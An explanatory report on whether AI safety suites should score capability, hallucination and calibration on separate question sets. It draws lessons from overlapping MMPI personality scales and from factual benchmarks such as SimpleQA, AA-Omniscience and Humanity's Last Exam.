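# Separate test questions for capability, hallucination and calibration in AI safety evaluation

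## What a safety suite scores, and how two scores can share questions

A safety suite is a fixed collection of tests that produces several scores for one AI model. Each property the suite is meant to score is called an axis. Three common axes for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are capability (what the model can do), hallucination (how often it asserts falsehoods) and calibration (whether its confidence matches its accuracy). Each test is made up of items, which are single questions with their answer keys.

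*Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes the center's AI Dashboard, for example, which has three leaderboards, for text, vision and risk. The risk board averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower means safer. One of the six compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on hard academic questions, and another checks whether the model gives false answers under pressure. The text and risk boards both use text-based adventure games. The text board scores how well a model plays them, and the risk board scores how often it takes harmful actions.

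If a developer changes a model and all of its scores improve, the model may have improved in several ways, or the suite may have counted one improvement several times because it computed every score from the same questions. An obvious remedy is to use separate questions for each score, but how much this helps depends on why the scores changed.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of items with a good or bad outcome, and that 89% use predefined, fixed data. A typical safety score is therefore a percentage over a fixed list of items, so anything peculiar about the list affects the score.

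### The scores and their denominators

All the definitions use the same hypothetical model as an example. It gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 20. It states 75% confidence in each of its 80 answers.

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, here 60%. The abstention rate is the share it declines to answer, here 20%.

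The hallucination rate is the share of responses that assert something false, and its denominator varies from one test to the next. The model made 20 false assertions. Out of 100 questions asked, that is 20%; out of 80 answers given, it is 25%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the two apart. Write A for the event that the model answers and E for the event that it errs:

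$$P(A \text{ and } E) = P(A) \times P(E \mid A)$$

For the invented model, the equation is 0.20 = 0.80 × 0.25. A developer can lower the left side by getting the model to answer fewer questions, without making any answer more reliable. For long answers, some tests split the text into single claims and check each one, so the rate is per claim rather than per question.

Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. The invented model says 75% and is right on 60 of its 80 answers, which is also 75%, so its calibration error is zero. Had it said 95%, the error would be 20 percentage points. Real models state many different confidences, so evaluators usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

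$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. *HalluScan* (2026) applies the same idea to hallucination detectors, programs that estimate how likely a response is to be false. A detector's score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance that the response is false. One detector in that study gave most responses scores between 0.05 and 0.20, but between 39% and 69% of those responses were hallucinations.

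Hallucination and calibration are separate properties, even when a suite computes both from the same answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows this with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence hallucinates every time, but its calibration error is zero. If it were always right and still stated 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate, but its calibration error would be 100%.

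### A score is a rule applied to a set of items

A suite computes each of these scores by applying a scoring rule to a set of items, called a dataset. Two scores can share a dataset, a scoring rule, or both.

Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation*, from a German infection-research centre, shows how much the rule alone can do. The centre asked 57 language models about 200 species names that it had made up, so that any confident description counts as a hallucination. When it counted only moderate or extensive hallucinations, the weakest models produced them on about 65% of the names. When it also counted limited answers as partial hallucinations, the worst rate rose to about 92%. The models and the names were the same both times. (This dataset could not double as a capability test. A model that refused every question would do perfectly on it.)

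A suite does the opposite, applying one rule to two datasets, when it reports the percentage correct on school arithmetic and the percentage correct on competition mathematics.

A suite that uses the same questions and the same grading for two scores reports the same information twice, which is easier to do by accident than it sounds. For example, suppose a model answers every question on a factual quiz, and the suite reports the percentage right as "capability" and the percentage wrong as "hallucination". The second figure is 100 minus the first, so it adds no information.

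Evaluators must mark answers right or wrong before they can compute a calibration error, so a calibration dataset always yields an accuracy score as well. A suite can still take its headline capability score from other questions.

### Three degrees of sharing

Datasets can also overlap without being identical. It helps to sort the overlap by how close it is.

Two scores overlap most closely when they use the same items. Accuracy and calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, are both computed from the same 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Near-duplicates also count as shared items. These are items that differ only in small changes of wording or numbers, such as a sum about 12 apples in one test and 15 pears in the other. Two scores are item-disjoint if they share no items, including near-duplicates.

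Two scores can use different items from the same source. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with problems taken from a popular programming-tutorial site. The top-scoring models are those that had the site in their training data. If a suite used half of those problems to score capability and the other half to score how often a model invents functions that do not exist, no problem would appear twice, but a model that had memorised the site would have an advantage on both halves. Scores are source-disjoint if they share no items and their items come from different original collections.

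Two scores are linked most loosely when their questions differ but test the same ability. GSM8K's grade-school word problems and MATH's competition problems differ in content and difficulty, but both are meant to measure mathematical reasoning. A model that excels on one should tend to excel on the other, and the Stanford AIMS Lab counts such agreement as evidence that both tests work. Separating the datasets will not remove this link, and an evaluator should not want to remove it.

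### Item-specific and general effects

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model or its prompt whose effect the suite is meant to measure. Scores can also change for reasons nobody intended, such as an error in an answer key. In either case, the change is one of two kinds.

An item-specific effect comes from particular test items, for example because their answer keys are wrong or because the items or their answers were in the model's training data (contamination). A general effect is a change in behaviour that would also appear on new items of the same kind, such as when a new prompt makes a model more cautious everywhere.

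The invented model from above gives an example of each. In the first, ten answer keys are wrong, all on questions the model answered correctly, so the suite marks those ten answers wrong. In the second, the keys are correct, but the developer adds an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. The model then answers only 50 questions and gets 45 right, while still stating 75% confidence in each answer.

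| Score on the same 100 questions | Original | Ten wrong keys | Instruction to abstain when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate, per question asked | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate, per answer given | 25% | 37.5% | 10% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 12.5 points | 15 points |

The wrong answer keys make the model look less capable, more prone to hallucinate and overconfident. These results all come from one clerical error, but a reader could mistake them for three independent findings. If each score had come from its own dataset, and only the capability set had contained the wrong keys, accuracy would have fallen and the other scores would not have changed.

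The instruction to abstain changes how the model behaves on any question, so accuracy, hallucination rate and calibration error would rightly have changed even if each had been measured on a separate dataset.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that claimed reductions in hallucination often come from making the model refuse more readily, which prevents some errors but also withholds useful answers, and doesn't improve the model's underlying ability. The paper recommends measuring how much an intervention worsens performance on a wide range of other tasks, as well as how many correct answers it loses on the dataset it targets.

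A formula from the Stanford AIMS Lab makes the distinction more exact. It splits the response $Y_{ij}$ of model $i$ to item $j$ into three parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \gamma_j N_i + z_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability that the test is after, and $\lambda_j$ is how strongly item $j$ depends on it. $N_i$ is some irrelevant trait of the model that affects many items at once, such as a habit of choosing option A in multiple-choice questions, and $\gamma_j$ is the item's sensitivity to that trait. Whatever is peculiar to the single item goes into $z_{ij}$. Within one score, a disturbance in $z_{ij}$ is mere noise, and a long enough test averages most of it away. But if two axes score the same item, the same $z_{ij}$ enters both scores, and what was noise in each becomes a link between them. (Psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, has a formula for the correlation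 that shared questions produce on their own; the classic case is a personality inventory, the MMPI.)

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction for accuracy alone. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. They need different error bars, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Leaked answers to a few questions raise benchmark accuracy while barely changing generalized accuracy, whereas a general effect changes both.

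The claim to test is then this: separate datasets keep item-specific effects from spreading across axes, while general effects may still move every score.

The middle term of the formula suggests that the claim needs qualifying, because two scores can share an effect even when they share no questions. If a whole tutorial site leaks into the training data, the leak affects more than a few items but not every new coding question. Scores based on different questions from that site would still rise together, and only scores based on different sources would avoid the problem. A habit of choosing option A is harder to avoid, since it can affect two multiple-choice datasets from unrelated collections. Separating the questions also prevents an evaluator from checking whether a model was unsure on the questions it got wrong, which requires both scores from the same questions.

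### The term and the literatures that bear on it

"Substrate disjointness" is not an established term, but it would be a natural name for keeping the datasets of different axes apart. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from a group of governments, uses "disjoint" in a related rule. It tells evaluators to split a benchmark into three disjoint sets: a handful of items for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final reported result. It describes tuning on the reported items as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. The rule separates stages of work rather than axes, and it requires only that the items differ, so all three sets may come from a single source.

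The same guidance comes closer to recommending separate questions when it discusses what a test is for. It says that if the property under test has sub-components, evaluators should measure them separately, or at least in a way that does not confound them with the target. But a suite could follow this advice by applying three scoring rules to one set of questions.

Most of the relevant evidence comes from three kinds of research with other aims. The first is psychometrics, which has dealt with overlapping tests for far longer than AI research has. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske formalised one of its main tools, in which researchers measure several traits by several methods, then check that scores for the same trait agree and that scores for different traits do not agree too closely. The second is benchmark audits, which look for leaked, duplicated and faulty items. The Stanford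 AIMS Lab cites a screening method by Sang Truong and colleagues that, across nine benchmarks, reached a precision of up to 84% among the 50 items it flagged as most suspect. The third is evaluation studies, which compare several scores across many models, or for one model before and after an intervention.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists both disentangling safety from performance and test-set contamination among the field's open problems. It places the first under the scientific understanding of models and the second under methods of development and deployment. Questions that count toward two scores belong under both headings, because a leaked or faulty question can make safety and performance look more entangled than they are.

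## Personality scales that share questions: the MMPI

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental disorders. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley introduced it in 1940. Its second edition, the MMPI-2 of 1989, has 567 statements that a person marks true or false. The main results are scores on ten clinical scales, eight of which matter here: Hypochondriasis (Scale 1), Depression (2), Hysteria (3), Psychopathic Deviate (4), Paranoia (6), Psychasthenia (7, an old name for anxious and obsessive worry), Schizophrenia (8) and Hypomania (9). A single answer can count on as many as five of these scales.

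### How one answer came to count several times

Hathaway and McKinley built the scales for different disorders from one pool of statements. They used a method called empirical keying, which *The Factor Structure of the MMPI–2 Restructured Clinical (RC) Scales* (Hoelzle and Meyer, 2008) describes. They gave the statements to patients with one diagnosis, such as depression, and to a comparison group of normal people. Any statement that the two groups answered differently went onto the scale for that diagnosis, whatever the statement was about. They repeated this with the same pool for the other diagnoses, and a statement could go onto more than one scale.

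Many statements qualified for two scales because the patient groups had a lot in common. Most were in psychiatric hospitals, where patients tend to be unhappy and short of energy whatever their diagnosis. A statement about tiredness could therefore separate patients with schizophrenia from the comparison group just as well as it could separate depressed patients.

In *The Trials of Separating Bath Water From Baby* (2006), Nichols counted 259 items on the eight scales, of which 101 (39%) are on more than one scale. Of these, 66 are on two scales, 29 on three, 4 on four and 2 on five. Scale 1 shares 20 of its 32 items with Scale 3, and Scales 7 and 8 share 17 items.

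The shared items are one reason the scores move together. In some samples, Scales 7 and 8 share 75% or more of their variance, which means a correlation of about 0.87 or higher. This is a problem for a test meant to tell disorders apart, because Scale 7 was supposed to identify a neurosis and Scale 8 a psychosis. Nichols adds that the shared items tend to be the most obvious symptoms, such as low mood and poor concentration. These symptoms are useful for detecting that something is wrong with a person but poor at indicating which disorder the person has.

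Some of the overlap is legitimate. People with hypochondriasis and people with hysteria both complain of bodily symptoms, and a scale for either condition would be bad if it left those complaints out. Scales that share items can also be useful together. Lewis Goldberg found in 1965 that a simple index based on the difference between Scales 7 and 8 sorted neurotic from psychotic profiles better than groups of trained psychologists did. The shared items don't prevent this, because an item that adds one point to both raw scores cancels out in the subtraction.

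So the correlation has two causes, the shared items and the shared symptoms, and it would be useful to know how much each contributes.

### The correlation that overlap produces alone

Suppose a tester draws items independently at random from a large pool, $n_A$ of them for score A and $n_B$ for score B, with $m$ items in both. One scoring rule turns the answer to item $j$ into a number $a_j$, and a second rule turns it into $b_j$. Each score is the mean over its own items. The covariance of the two means is then a sum over every pairing of an item from A with an item from B:

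$$\text{Cov}(\bar a, \bar b) = \frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{j \in A}\sum_{k \in B}\text{Cov}(a_j, b_k)$$

Two different items are independent, so their pairing adds nothing. The only pairings left are the $m$ in which an item meets itself, and each of them adds $\sigma_{ab}$, the covariance of the two scoring rules on a single item:

$$\text{Cov}(\bar a, \bar b) = \frac{m\,\sigma_{ab}}{n_A n_B}$$

A mean over $n$ independent items has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

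$$\text{Corr}(\bar a, \bar b) = \rho_{ab}\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}}$$

Here $\rho_{ab}$ is the correlation between the two rules on a single item. If both scores use the same rule, it equals 1 and drops out of the formula. If the second rule reverses the first, it equals −1, and the overlap lowers the correlation between the scores. This can happen when a suite scores a language model for both accuracy and hallucination on the same questions.

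The same algebra applies to a questionnaire, where the items stay fixed and the people vary, if the items have equal variance and people's answers to different items are uncorrelated. If one scale has 40 items, another has 50, and they share 20, the correlation between their scores is 20 divided by the square root of 2,000, or about 0.45, and it comes entirely from the shared items.

Scales 1 and 3 of the MMPI-2 closely match this example. They have 32 and 60 items and share 20, so the formula gives 0.46. Scales 7 and 8 have 48 and 78 items and share 17, which gives 0.28. An average pair among the eight scales has about 50 items per scale and shares seven, which gives roughly 0.14.

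The actual correlations are much higher, with Nichols reporting an average of 0.59 between the eight scales in records from more than 52,000 patients. The difference between 0.59 and 0.14 can't be attributed to shared symptoms, because the formula assumes uncorrelated items and MMPI items are correlated.

Suppose that any two different items on the invented scales of 40 and 50 items now have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because unhappy people tend to say yes to all of them. The two scores then correlate at 0.91. If the tester replaced the 20 shared items on one scale with 20 new items of the same kind, the correlation would still be 0.83. The double counting therefore adds less than 0.08, compared with 0.45 when the items were unrelated. Double counting matters less when the scales are longer and their items correlate more strongly.

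### Correcting the correlation

One way to deal with shared items is to keep the scales as they are and adjust the correlation between them. In 1967, Bashaw and Anderson proposed a correction for replicated error. Every answer contains some chance error, such as a misread statement or a passing mood. When an answer counts on two scales, the same error enters both scores and inflates their correlation. This error is part of the item-specific term $z_{ij}$ in the response formula given earlier. Such a correction estimates the error variance of the shared items and subtracts it from the covariance, but leaves in whatever the shared items have in common with the rest of each scale. In 1981, Budescu and Rodgers examined corrections for the MMPI scales specifically.

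If all items have about the same error variance, the amount to take off the correlation is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}}\,\sqrt{(1-\alpha_A)(1-\alpha_B)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale's reliability, the share of its variance that does not come from chance error. The first factor is the overlap correlation from before. The second shrinks it, because a reliable scale has little error to replicate.

The usual estimate of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Restructured Clinical Scales of the MMPI–2*, Simms, Casillas and colleagues cite median alphas for the clinical scales ranging from 0.59 among men in the general population to 0.79 among female psychiatric patients. With these alphas, the correction for an average pair of scales is between 0.03 and 0.06. For Scales 1 and 3, which share the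 most items, it is about 0.10 at the higher reliability. These figures are rough because they combine medians from one set of samples with item counts for the whole test, but even a generous correction would leave most of the average correlation of 0.59.

Louis Hsu objected to the existing corrections in 1992. Any such correction requires deciding which part of a shared answer is error, and this is difficult. A patient who reports poor concentration may be reporting a real symptom that belongs to both depression and schizophrenia. If the symptom correlates weakly with the other items, most of its variance counts as error under alpha, and a correction based on alpha subtracts a real similarity between the two conditions. This matters for the MMPI because its clinical scales deliberately mix moods, thoughts and bodily complaints. A correlation table from a single sitting cannot separate lasting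 symptoms from chance slips, but asking the same people again a few weeks later would help.

Correcting the correlation also doesn't help the psychologist interpret an individual patient's two scores, since the same 17 answers raised both.

### Removing the shared items

The alternative is to delete items until the scales no longer overlap. Nichols tried several versions of this on the patient records. He measured how strongly the trimmed scales correlated with each other, and how strongly each correlated with its original.

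| Change to the eight scales | Average correlation between scales | Average correlation with the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Delete 37 items that measure general distress | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Delete the 35 items on three or more scales | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Delete both groups (62 items) | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Delete all 101 shared items | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Replace with the Restructured Clinical scales | 0.46 | 0.71 |

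Deleting every shared item halved the average correlation, from 0.59 to 0.29. This drop is at least five times the effect of the statistical correction, so ending the double counting cannot explain most of it. Part of the drop occurs because the scales become shorter and therefore noisier. In the invented example with items that correlate at 0.1, deleting the 20 shared items lowers the correlation to 0.73, compared with 0.83 when new items replace them. On the MMPI, deletion also removes the statements about low mood and worry that made all the scales rise together. The fall from 0.59 to 0.29 therefore does not mean that half of the original correlation was an artefact.

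Deleting items makes the scales less like the originals, as the last column shows. A scale that correlates at 0.74 with its original shares only 55% of its variance with it. The milder deletions seem a better compromise. The 35 items on three or more scales account for 131 of the 197 pairwise overlaps, and deleting them lowers the average correlation between scales to 0.39, while the trimmed scales still correlate at 0.94 with the originals.

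That last column needs some caution because every item in a trimmed scale also appears in its original, so the two would correlate even if the items were unrelated. Deleting all 101 shared items leaves fewer than two-fifths of the original places, and the overlap formula gives a correlation of about 0.62 for that alone, so the agreement of 0.74 is less impressive than it seems.

### The Restructured Clinical scales

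In 2003, Auke Tellegen and colleagues published a more thorough attempt at separation, the Restructured Clinical (RC) scales. In a statement on Pearson's *MMPI-2 RC Scales*, a page from the test's distributor, their developer gives his aim as keeping what the clinical scales predict while making them more distinct. The work took four steps:

1. The team built a scale for general unhappiness, which they called demoralization, starting from items on Scales 2 and 7.
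2. They analysed the items of each clinical scale together with the demoralization items. They dropped those that went with demoralization and chose one theme among the rest as the core of the scale.
3. They turned each core into a short "seed" scale.
4. They searched the whole MMPI-2 for further items that correlated with one seed and not with the others.

No item appears on more than one of the nine final scales, so the scales are item-disjoint as this report uses the term. The same person still answers all the items in one sitting.

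Simms and colleagues tested the new RC scales on 285 clients of a psychology clinic and 567 military veterans. The test's publisher, the University of Minnesota Press, paid for part of the study. The RC scales had 60% fewer items than the old scales. They correlated less with each other, related more clearly to other measures of personality and mental disorder, and added somewhat more to predictions. But they were not interchangeable with the old scales, and the new version of Scale 3 in particular measured something different.

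Separating the scales did not make them independent. In the records that Nichols used, they still correlated at 0.46 on average, although they shared no items. Hoelzle and Meyer examined the structure of the old and new scales in 448 patients, most of them psychiatric. They split each scale into three random packets of items and counted the dimensions that the packets formed. The new scales improved on the old ones, forming five dimensions instead of three, but the largest dimension still accounted for about 40% of the variance, compared with 47% in the old set. Patients who are doing badly in one respect tend to be doing badly in others, and rearranging the items cannot change that.

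Nichols argues that the restructuring did little about general distress and damaged the scales in the attempt. He has two main complaints.

The first concerns the demoralization scale. About 40% of its items are about depression, compared with about 20% in other measures of general distress. When the team used it to remove general distress from the Depression scale, they also removed some of the depression. The demoralization scale correlates at 0.95 with a separate MMPI measure of depression, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the two share 11 items. The restructured Depression scale correlates with that measure at only 0.76, a modest drop from the original Depression scale's 0.80.

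His other complaint is construct drift, his term for a scale gradually coming to measure something other than what its makers intended. On average, the team added about two items from elsewhere for every item in a seed scale, and each new item brought its own content. Up to a quarter of the items on the restructured Hypomania scale suggest hostility or intimidation, compared with only one on the original. He expects the new scale to miss manic patients who are not hostile and to flag hostile people who are not manic. The team dropped all the bodily symptoms from the restructured Hysteria scale, which now measures cynicism, and scored its items in the opposite direction from the original. Among men in the general population, it correlates at −0.42 with the original scale, and the formula implies a negative correlation when two scales share items but score them in opposite directions.

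Nichols credits the new version of Scale 8 with covering hallucinations and other strange experiences better than any earlier MMPI scale. But he objects that the manual's comparisons favoured the RC scales, because a scale with one theme will nearly always be better at predicting a rating with one theme, such as anxiousness. Psychiatric diagnoses, which combine many symptoms, would be a fairer target. Simms and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of this objection by testing both sets of scales against diagnoses from structured interviews. According to Hoelzle and Meyer, for several of those diagnoses neither set added much to the other. This suggests that cleaner separation brought little benefit on the harder task of predicting diagnoses, though it doesn't confirm the damage that Nichols feared.

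His criticism is strongest on the choice of replacement items, because a new item can change what a scale measures without anyone noticing, while anyone can check how deleting a shared item narrows it. Later MMPI developers nevertheless kept the rule against sharing. *The MMPI-2-RF personality psychopathology five (PSY-5-RF) scales*, by Harkness, McNulty and colleagues, describes five scales with 104 items in total. No item counts on more than one of the five, and none counts on the demoralization scale.

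### When removing items changes almost nothing

Researchers also worry when two separate questionnaires ask nearly the same thing. Weitkamp, Daniels and colleagues (2013), in *Health-related quality of life of children and adolescents with mental disorders*, studied how strongly emotional problems such as anxiety and depression were associated with a lower quality of life in young people starting psychotherapy in Germany. The questionnaires on emotional problems and quality of life both asked about sad mood and concentration, so a skeptic could argue that the correlation merely reflected the shared questions.

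The team removed three items on depressed mood from the psychological well-being scale and one item on concentration from the school well-being scale, then reran the analysis. Among the 73 patients who had filled in the questionnaires themselves, the standardised coefficient for emotional problems went from −0.71 to −0.72 for psychological well-being and from −0.50 to −0.47 for well-being at school. The overlap had contributed almost nothing to the first result and only a little to the second.

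With 73 patients the coefficients are imprecise, but the comparison uses the same patients both times, so it is good evidence that these four items did not create the association. It does not show that overlap on the MMPI is harmless, because the children answered the two questions about sadness separately, and a slip on one did not carry over to the other. In the formula, $m$ was zero even before the four items were removed. The questions shared a subject, and the remaining items covered it well enough for the association to remain.

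Teuchert, Kerner auch Koerner and colleagues (2025) also removed overlapping items in *How Does Adult Temperament Relate to ADHD Symptom Domains?*, which compared 79 adults with ADHD, a disorder of attention and impulse control, with 79 adults without it. One of the temperament traits they measured was effortful control, the ability to direct one's own attention and behaviour. Deciding which items overlap takes a lot of judgement, because questions about effortful control can read much like a list of ADHD symptoms. The team removed 5 of the 19 items on effortful control, 2 of the 25 on negative emotion and 1 of the 17 on surgency, a trait close to extraversion.

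They kept some items that overlapped in wording, including one about finding it hard to concentrate when distressed. They reasoned that controlling one's attention under emotional strain is central to effortful control, while the official symptoms of ADHD describe inattention in general. Removing such items would have reduced the overlap but made the scale worse. With the trimmed scales, effortful control was still the strongest predictor of a diagnosis. Each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of having ADHD by about 0.07.

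Both studies examine what this report counts as near-duplicates. Chance error is a smaller problem with near-duplicates than with one answer scored twice, because respondents answer each copy separately. Separate answers do not protect against a fault that affects both copies, such as a wording that respondents consistently misunderstand.

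## One set of factual questions scored for accuracy, hallucination and calibration

Several well-known tests of factual knowledge count each question toward more than one score. Their designers chose to do this, whereas on the MMPI it was a by-product of how the scales were built. SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam all use short-answer questions that a grader can check against a key. Each yields an accuracy score and at least one score for hallucination or calibration.

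### How each test turns answers into scores

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI. One of them asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A grading model compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model gets $c$ questions right and $i$ wrong out of $N$, its two basic scores are

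$$\text{overall correct} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{correct given attempted} = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

The headline figure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to $2c/(N+c+i)$.

The team also measured calibration on SimpleQA. They asked each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence, and the models consistently overstated their confidence. In a second test, they asked the same question 100 times to see whether the answers a model gave more often were more accurate. Both methods need new replies, separate from those graded for accuracy, so a random error in one reply doesn't affect both accuracy and calibration, but an error in the answer key does because the same key grades every reply.

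AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The grader has a fourth category, partially correct, for answers such as "25" when the key says 24.8. With $p$ partially correct answers and $a$ abstentions, the scores are

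$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

This hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all the questions it did not get fully right. The invented model from the background had a rate of 20% per question asked and 25% per answer given. Under this formula its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to half of the 40 questions it did not get right.

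The published results show that models with the same accuracy can hallucinate at different rates. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. These rates mean that Grok 4 gave false answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best Omniscience Index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Jackson and colleagues use "calibration" to mean a model's restraint in answering, but they don't ask models to state a confidence, so the test doesn't measure calibration error in the usual sense.

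*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) does report one. Its standard prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. From the same replies, evaluators compute accuracy and a root-mean-square calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right)^2}$$

This is the expected calibration error with the gaps squared, so a few large gaps count for more than many small ones. The exam gives no credit for "I don't know".

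### Scores that follow from one another

Leaving partial answers aside, every reply is right, wrong or an abstention, so the false-answer rate per question asked is

$$\frac{i}{N} = 1 - \frac{c}{N} - \frac{a}{N}$$

If a model never abstains, its false-answer rate is exactly one minus its accuracy. GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions on SimpleQA. It got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, so its accuracy alone was enough to predict its false-answer rate to within one percentage point.

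The false-answer rate is informative when models abstain at different rates. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and Claude 3 Haiku 5.1%. But Haiku declined three-quarters of the questions and gave false answers to 19.6%, while GPT-4o mini gave false answers to 90.5%. A suite that forces models to answer every question hides this difference.

Calibration error also depends on accuracy, but less strictly. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, every published accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was below 30% in September 2025, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. A model that claims 95% confidence in every answer and is right on 20% of questions has a calibration error of 75 points. If its accuracy rose to 40% and its confidence stayed the same, the error would fall to 55 points, though the model would be no better at telling which of its answers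 were wrong. So on very hard questions, differences in accuracy may account for much of the variation in calibration error between overconfident models.

### Caution and leaked answers on 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence every time and gets 400 right. Its accuracy is 40%, it gives false answers to 60% of the questions, and its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 percentage points.

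The developer then adds an instruction that makes the model more cautious but gives it no new knowledge. The model now abstains on 500 questions, 450 of which it would have got wrong. It answers the other 500 as before, still at 80% confidence, and gets 350 right. Accuracy falls to 35%, and false answers fall to 15% of all questions. Since 70% of the attempted answers are right, the confidence gap shrinks to 10 points.

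Now suppose the developer adds no instruction, but some of the test answers leak into the training data and 60 of the model's wrong answers become right. Accuracy rises to 46%, false answers fall to 54% and the gap narrows to 34 points.

| Score on the same 1,000 questions | Start | Model abstains on 500 | 60 answers leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 35% | 46% |
| False answers, per question asked | 60% | 15% | 54% |
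| Confidence gap on attempted questions | 40 points | 10 points | 34 points |
| SimpleQA F-score | 40% | 46.7% | 46% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| Omniscience Index | −20 | +20 | −8 |

The F-score is nearly the same after the instruction as after the leak, so it can't be used alone to tell which happened. It also rewards guessing whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole of this kind and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer.

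The leak leaves AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate at 100% for this model, which never abstains and so answers wrongly on every question it can't get right. The rate would also stay at 23% for the cautious model if the 60 leaked answers fell evenly across the 650 questions that model either missed or declined. It would then have about 136 wrong answers out of the 590 questions it still could not get right, while false answers per question asked would fall from 15% to 13.6%. A well-chosen denominator can therefore provide some of the protection that separate questions would. However, the rate would fall if the leak mostly reached questions the model used to answer wrongly, and it gives no protection against wrong answer keys, which cause right answers to be counted as false.

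Real instructions to abstain are less efficient than the invented one. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a prompting method on eleven models with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model first lists the facts needed to answer the question, then rates its confidence in each, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. Compared with an ordinary prompt that made the models reason step by step and always pick an option, the method reduced false answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions and raised accuracy on the questions answered from 86.9% to 89.7%.

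However, the models answered only 87.6% of the questions, so their accuracy over all 817 fell from about 87% to about 79%. In 69% of the abstentions, the model would have answered correctly, which Şenol counts as lost value. That share was only 10% in the invented example. But the TruthfulQA models were right about 87% of the time without abstaining, so if they had abstained at random, about 87% of the withheld answers would have been correct. The method was better than chance at finding doubtful answers, though not by a wide margin.

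### The same changes on separate question sets

Suppose the suite now has three non-overlapping sets of 1,000 questions, one for each axis, and the model starts out equally good on all of them. The table adds a case in which the model really does learn enough to get 6% more questions right.

| Change | Accuracy (capability set) | False answers (hallucination set) | Confidence gap (calibration set) |
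|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| 60 answers leak from the capability set | 46% | 60% | 40 points |
| 60 answers leak from the hallucination set | 40% | 54% | 40 points |
| 60 answers leak from the calibration set | 40% | 60% | 34 points |
| Model learns to abstain when unsure | 35% | 15% | 10 points |
| Model gains real knowledge | 46% | 54% | 34 points |

On a shared set, real learning and a leak of the test questions give the same scores for accuracy (46%), hallucination (54%) and calibration (34 points). On separate sets, learning changes all three scores, while a leak changes only the score whose questions leaked. This seems to be the best argument for separate sets. However, a change in how often the model abstains still affects all three scores, so separate sets would not stop an evaluator from mistaking one change in caution for several improvements.

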